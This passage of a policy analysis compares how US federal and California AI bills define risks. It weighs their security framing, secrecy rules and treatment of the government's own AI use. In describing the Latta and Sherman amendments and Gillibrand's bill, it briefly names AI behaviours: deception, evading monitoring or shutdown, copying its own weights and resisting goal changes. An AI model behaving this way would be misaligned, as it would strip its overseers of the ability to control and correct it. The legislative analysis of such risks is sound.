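The legal definitions in five texts support only part of that criticism. Two of them, Bob Latta's antitrust amendment and the Banks–Gillibrand bill on large AI contractors, concern defense bills or the Pentagon. S. 5616, the 2024 testing bill, dealt with security risks but gave the work to the Commerce Department. The FRONTIER Act would also regulate developers through Commerce. The fifth is SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI law, which did not have to satisfy an armed services committee.

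| Risk | Latta amendment | Banks–Gillibrand bill | S. 5616 | FRONTIER Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Yes | Possibly, as "concerning" behavior | Yes | If catastrophic | If catastrophic |
| Cyberattack | Yes | Attacks on the contractor's models or data | Yes | If catastrophic | If catastrophic |
| Theft by foreign states | Yes, by a "covered nation" | Theft by anyone | Security standards for weights | Theft by anyone | Theft by anyone, if it leads to death or injury |
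| Loss of human control | Yes | Evading safeguards, acting unprompted | No | Yes | If catastrophic, or if it causes death or injury |
| Self-improving AI | Yes, if it could lead to certain other risks | Not named | No | Not named | Not named |
| Discrimination | No | No | No | No | No |
| Consumer harm | No | No | No | Only catastrophic theft or fraud | Only catastrophic theft or fraud |
| Harm to children | No | No | No | No | No |
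| Labor | No | No | No | No | No |

The Banks–Gillibrand column follows Vincent's description of the bill. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

The last four rows are nearly the same in every column. The FRONTIER Act and SB 53 leave out discrimination and harm to children even though neither has the security label. A focus on catastrophes seems to be enough to exclude these harms, whichever committee writes the rule. *The Great American AI Act*, the U.S. House of Representatives' June draft behind the FRONTIER Act, also had worker protections and sections on international cooperation and public research data. The sponsors left those out of the FRONTIER Act even though they weren't writing it for a defense bill.

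A legislature can also address other harms in separate laws. Two weeks after Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, he signed a California law on companion chatbots that, among other things, requires operators to remind children every three hours to take a break. A narrow rule on frontier AI does the most damage to people outside its scope when it comes with broad preemption. If Congress passed a bill that addressed stolen model weights and blocked every state law on AI, children in California could lose that protection without a federal one to replace it.

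### What the security frame lets in

The House Rules Committee's text of Latta's amendment covers loss of control, even though many people think of it as the most speculative AI risk. The text includes AI that would "substantially reduce" people's ability to monitor it, contain it or shut it down, including through deception. (The amendment also uses the phrase "loss of operational control", but there it refers to critical infrastructure such as a power grid.) The amendment is also the only one of the five texts that names AI improving itself, which counts if it creates a reasonable risk of weapons, damage to infrastructure or loss of control.

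Latta's definition also has no minimum number of deaths, so it would include the risk from a model that could help someone make enough nerve agent to kill 30 people. The U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act would not count that as a catastrophic risk unless the attack also did enormous property damage.

Gillibrand's June bill is similarly broad. The U.S. Senate text would require contractors to report a model that tried to copy its own weights out of the company's systems. They would also have to report "automated research and development toward increasingly powerful artificial systems" if the Pentagon didn't already know about it. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent. In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed making companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

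A sponsor can apparently promote a bill as a defense against China and still include risks such as loss of control over advanced AI in its text. Senator Jim Banks's office put "Chinese Espionage" in the headline of its July press release on the Schiff–Banks bill, then listed loss of control among the dangers that companies could work on together. The House and Senate amendments define the risks in almost the same words, but Latta's title refers to "frontier model risks", while the title in the Congressional Record (2026) refers to "adversarial threats and AI security risks".

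One reason for caution is that Latta's definition permits companies to cooperate. They have no reason to object to a long list of risks when each item protects them from a lawsuit, but they would probably fight over every item if the list determined when an official could stop a release. S. 5616, which would have given an official that power, has the shortest list. For anything beyond weapons and cyber risks, the bill would have required only a study of "unforeseen challenges and new risks" every two years, with the first due within three years.

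So drafters may be narrowing what their bills cover in exchange for stronger requirements, though Gillibrand's June bill has both a long list and a real duty to report. Timing could also explain the difference, since Romney introduced S. 5616 in December 2024 and the other security bills came in 2026, after AI agents had become much more capable.

### The Sherman amendments

Brad Sherman's two amendments to the House defense bill went further than any of the five texts. The first was a statement of opinion. According to the House Rules Committee's copy, it would have had Congress endorse research with AI companies on controlling systems that develop "self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation, self-replication" or their own goals.

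The House Rules Committee's copy of the second shows an addition to one of the bill's definitions, which would have covered AI that "may possess" the ability to cause a widespread loss of human control, or that shows signs of self-awareness, deception, recursive self-improvement or avoiding shutdown. It also lists "instrumental goal presentation", probably a typo for "preservation", which means that a system resists changes to its goals because it couldn't achieve its current goals if they were changed.

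Parts of the amendment would make poor law. Its example of self-awareness is the capacity to "maintain and use an internal model of itself over time", which, read literally, could describe a factory robot that keeps track of its own arm. The amendment also uses the term "indicator properties", which Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues used in 2023 for features that scientific theories associate with consciousness. Their checklist is for researchers, and a contracting officer couldn't apply it as a test. Avoiding shutdown is much easier to observe, since a tester can see what a model does when told to stop.

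The amendments show that a member could see a defense bill as a natural place for such language, but not that the House would accept it, because the Rules Committee did not allow a vote on either one.

### When it matters who did it

The security frame also narrows Latta's amendment by making some risks depend on who is responsible. If two thieves copy the same model's weights, one for a company controlled by the Chinese government and the other for an American competitor, the amendment treats the thefts differently. The first is automatically a covered risk because the beneficiary belongs to a "covered nation", a legal term for China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The second is covered only if it creates a substantial risk of weapons, damage to infrastructure, loss of control or dangerous self-improvement.

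A company that wanted to warn its rivals about a careless American data center might be less sure of Latta's protection than one that suspected a Chinese spy, though the developer's security failure may be the same in both cases. The FRONTIER Act would require a report on each, while SB 53 requires a report on neither until someone is hurt.

Drafters can avoid the problem by defining security more broadly. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, did so in July in a bill on testing models before release (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill defines a frontier model by its performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, "national economic security, or public health or safety". An official could treat a chatbot that encourages teenagers to harm themselves as a public health risk, though a company would surely dispute that. Discrimination would be much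 harder to fit into the definition.

### Who gets to see the information

Critics of Latta's amendment have a stronger case against its secrecy than its scope. The notice that companies send the Attorney General and the FTC before a joint delay would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, along with anything derived from it that would reveal its contents. Agencies can sometimes choose to release exempt records, but officials would have to withhold these "without discretion".

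The amendment also restricts the government, which could use a notice "solely" for the part of the amendment that lets it go to court to stop anticompetitive conduct. If two developers reported that their newest models could help a beginner make a pathogen, the FTC could use the notice to investigate the developers for collusion. Read literally, the amendment wouldn't let the FTC use the notice to warn hospitals or to ask CAISI to check a third company's model for the same danger.

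That may be a drafting mistake. Much of the secrecy language matches the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which the Business Software Alliance wants Congress to renew. But the 2015 law also lets agencies use company-submitted information to prevent deaths and serious injuries, and neither Latta's amendment nor the Senate version has such a clause.

Courts would have somewhat better access than the public. An exemption from public records requests doesn't by itself stop a judge from ordering a company to produce documents. If a customer sued over a delay, the companies would have to prove their good faith by showing the court some evidence, perhaps under seal. But the customer would first have to suspect that an agreement existed. Researchers would get no information, not even the number of notices, so nobody outside the government could tell how often developers were finding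 dangerous models.

Other AI legislation also keeps some information confidential. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the FRONTIER Act lets companies redact what they publish. But California has to publish an anonymized summary of incidents every year, starting in 2027, and the FRONTIER Act requires companies to justify their redactions. Security bills can include similar protections. S. 5616 called for yearly statistics on how many models the office had reviewed and what it decided, although they would have gone to Congress. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems* describes a bill from Todd Young and Mark Kelly, both on the Senate Intelligence Committee, that would have the National Security Agency write guidance on protecting AI from foreign theft and sabotage. The bill also requires public, unclassified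 versions of the agency's reports. Adding a sentence to Latta's version that requires a yearly count of notices would fix much of what is wrong with it.

Classification can hide the scope of a rule as well as its results. The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations is public, but President Trump's June order defines "covered frontier models" through classified benchmarks, as ML Strategies, a Washington consulting firm, points out. Outsiders therefore can't tell which models the order covers or argue that it leaves out the wrong ones.

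### The government's own AI

The security bills address the government's own use of AI better than the FRONTIER Act and SB 53 do. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government", and SB 53 has the same exclusion. If the military lawfully used a model in an operation that killed 60 people, neither would count that as a catastrophic risk.

Gillibrand's June bill is mostly about such uses. It would prohibit AI from launching nuclear weapons or carrying out mass surveillance of Americans, according to the Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill To Regulate The Pentagon’s Use* (2026). For other "high-consequence" uses, such as recommending targets, a very senior Pentagon official would have to approve the system in writing. The Pentagon would normally have to tell the armed services committees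 15 days before first using that category of system, but in extraordinary circumstances it could tell them up to 48 hours afterward.

The bill also lists civil liberties among the risks that make a use high-consequence. National-security framing can therefore cover individual rights when the government threatens them. Latta's amendment and the Banks–Gillibrand bill don't cover those rights, since they concern what companies do.

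### Does the label shift power to the executive?

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described a process they called securitization, in which a political leader presents an issue as a threat to survival. If the audience accepts this, the leader can justify measures that people would otherwise reject, such as secrecy or emergency orders. The three scholars generally preferred to return issues to ordinary political debate.

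The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic fits the theory well, since officials cited a security threat and acted without a hearing or a public rule. The closed drafting of the Senate's defense bill is a less dramatic example. Six of the Armed Services Committee's seven subcommittees also met in private this year, according to the Congressional Research Service. The executive branch is also settling on its own much of its relationship with AI developers, through a task force under Jay Clayton that DiMolfetta describes.

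A reporting duty in a defense act fits less well. Congress would have to vote for it, and a company could challenge it in court. The statute could also set deadlines for officials and require them to explain their decisions. Rita Floyd, another scholar of the subject, argues in *The Morality of Security* (2019) that treating something as a security threat can be justified if the threat is real and the response is proportionate. By that standard, a duty to report stolen model weights within 72 hours is easy to defend. But Congress can't count on a security power staying within its original purpose. Commerce based its power over Anthropic on an export law that Congress had put in a defense act eight years earlier, when few people were thinking about chatbots.

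The best reply to the critics is that narrow rules pass, as Kraus's account of past defense acts suggests, and Congress can widen them later. An enacted rule that covers only theft protects people better than a comprehensive one that never passes. Lawmakers also try to add to bills when something goes wrong, as Suhas Subramanyam did after the Hugging Face attack that Kelley described.

However, rules tend to expand to cover related subjects. Congress has greatly expanded foreign investment screening since 1975, but the screening still covers only foreign investors. A duty to report stolen model weights could easily expand to cover models that escape control, because the same engineers would notice both and the same officials could read the reports. It is much less likely to expand to cover biased hiring tools, which would need different experts and committees.

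The executive branch can also widen a rule secretly. Section 215 of the 2001 Patriot Act let the government demand business records for terrorism investigations. From 2006, a secret court allowed the National Security Agency to use it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. The public learned of this from a leak in 2013, and Congress ended the program in 2015. Voters and most members of Congress can't judge whether a rule needs widening, or has already gone too far, if they can't see how officials use it. The secrecy in Latta's amendment is therefore more worrying than its list of risks.

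### From safety institute to standards center

CAISI's history is a test of what happens when an agency's purpose moves toward security. The Commerce Department set up CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023. The institute's stated mission was to advance the science of AI safety, and it said it worked on risks to national security, public safety and individual rights.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new mission was to be industry's main contact for testing and to evaluate "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list no longer included individual rights. The center would also assess foreign models for back doors and oppose foreign regulation that it considered burdensome to American companies. Yet in the same announcement, Lutnick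 complained that people had used national security as a "guise" for censorship and regulation.

The stated mission of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation narrowed, but its tests changed less. In late 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute, it and its British counterpart published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The tests covered biology, hacking and software development, but not discrimination. Its task force with the National Security Agency and other agencies also predates President Trump's second term.

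The change of president makes it hard to attribute the other changes to the security label. In March 2025, three months before the renaming, Wired reported that the institute's outside partners had received new instructions to reduce "ideological bias", with references to AI safety and fairness removed. The administration was removing similar language elsewhere in the government, so it might have dropped individual rights from the institute's mission whatever the institute was called.

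CAISI later studied one kind of bias. In a September 2025 evaluation, it reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models did.
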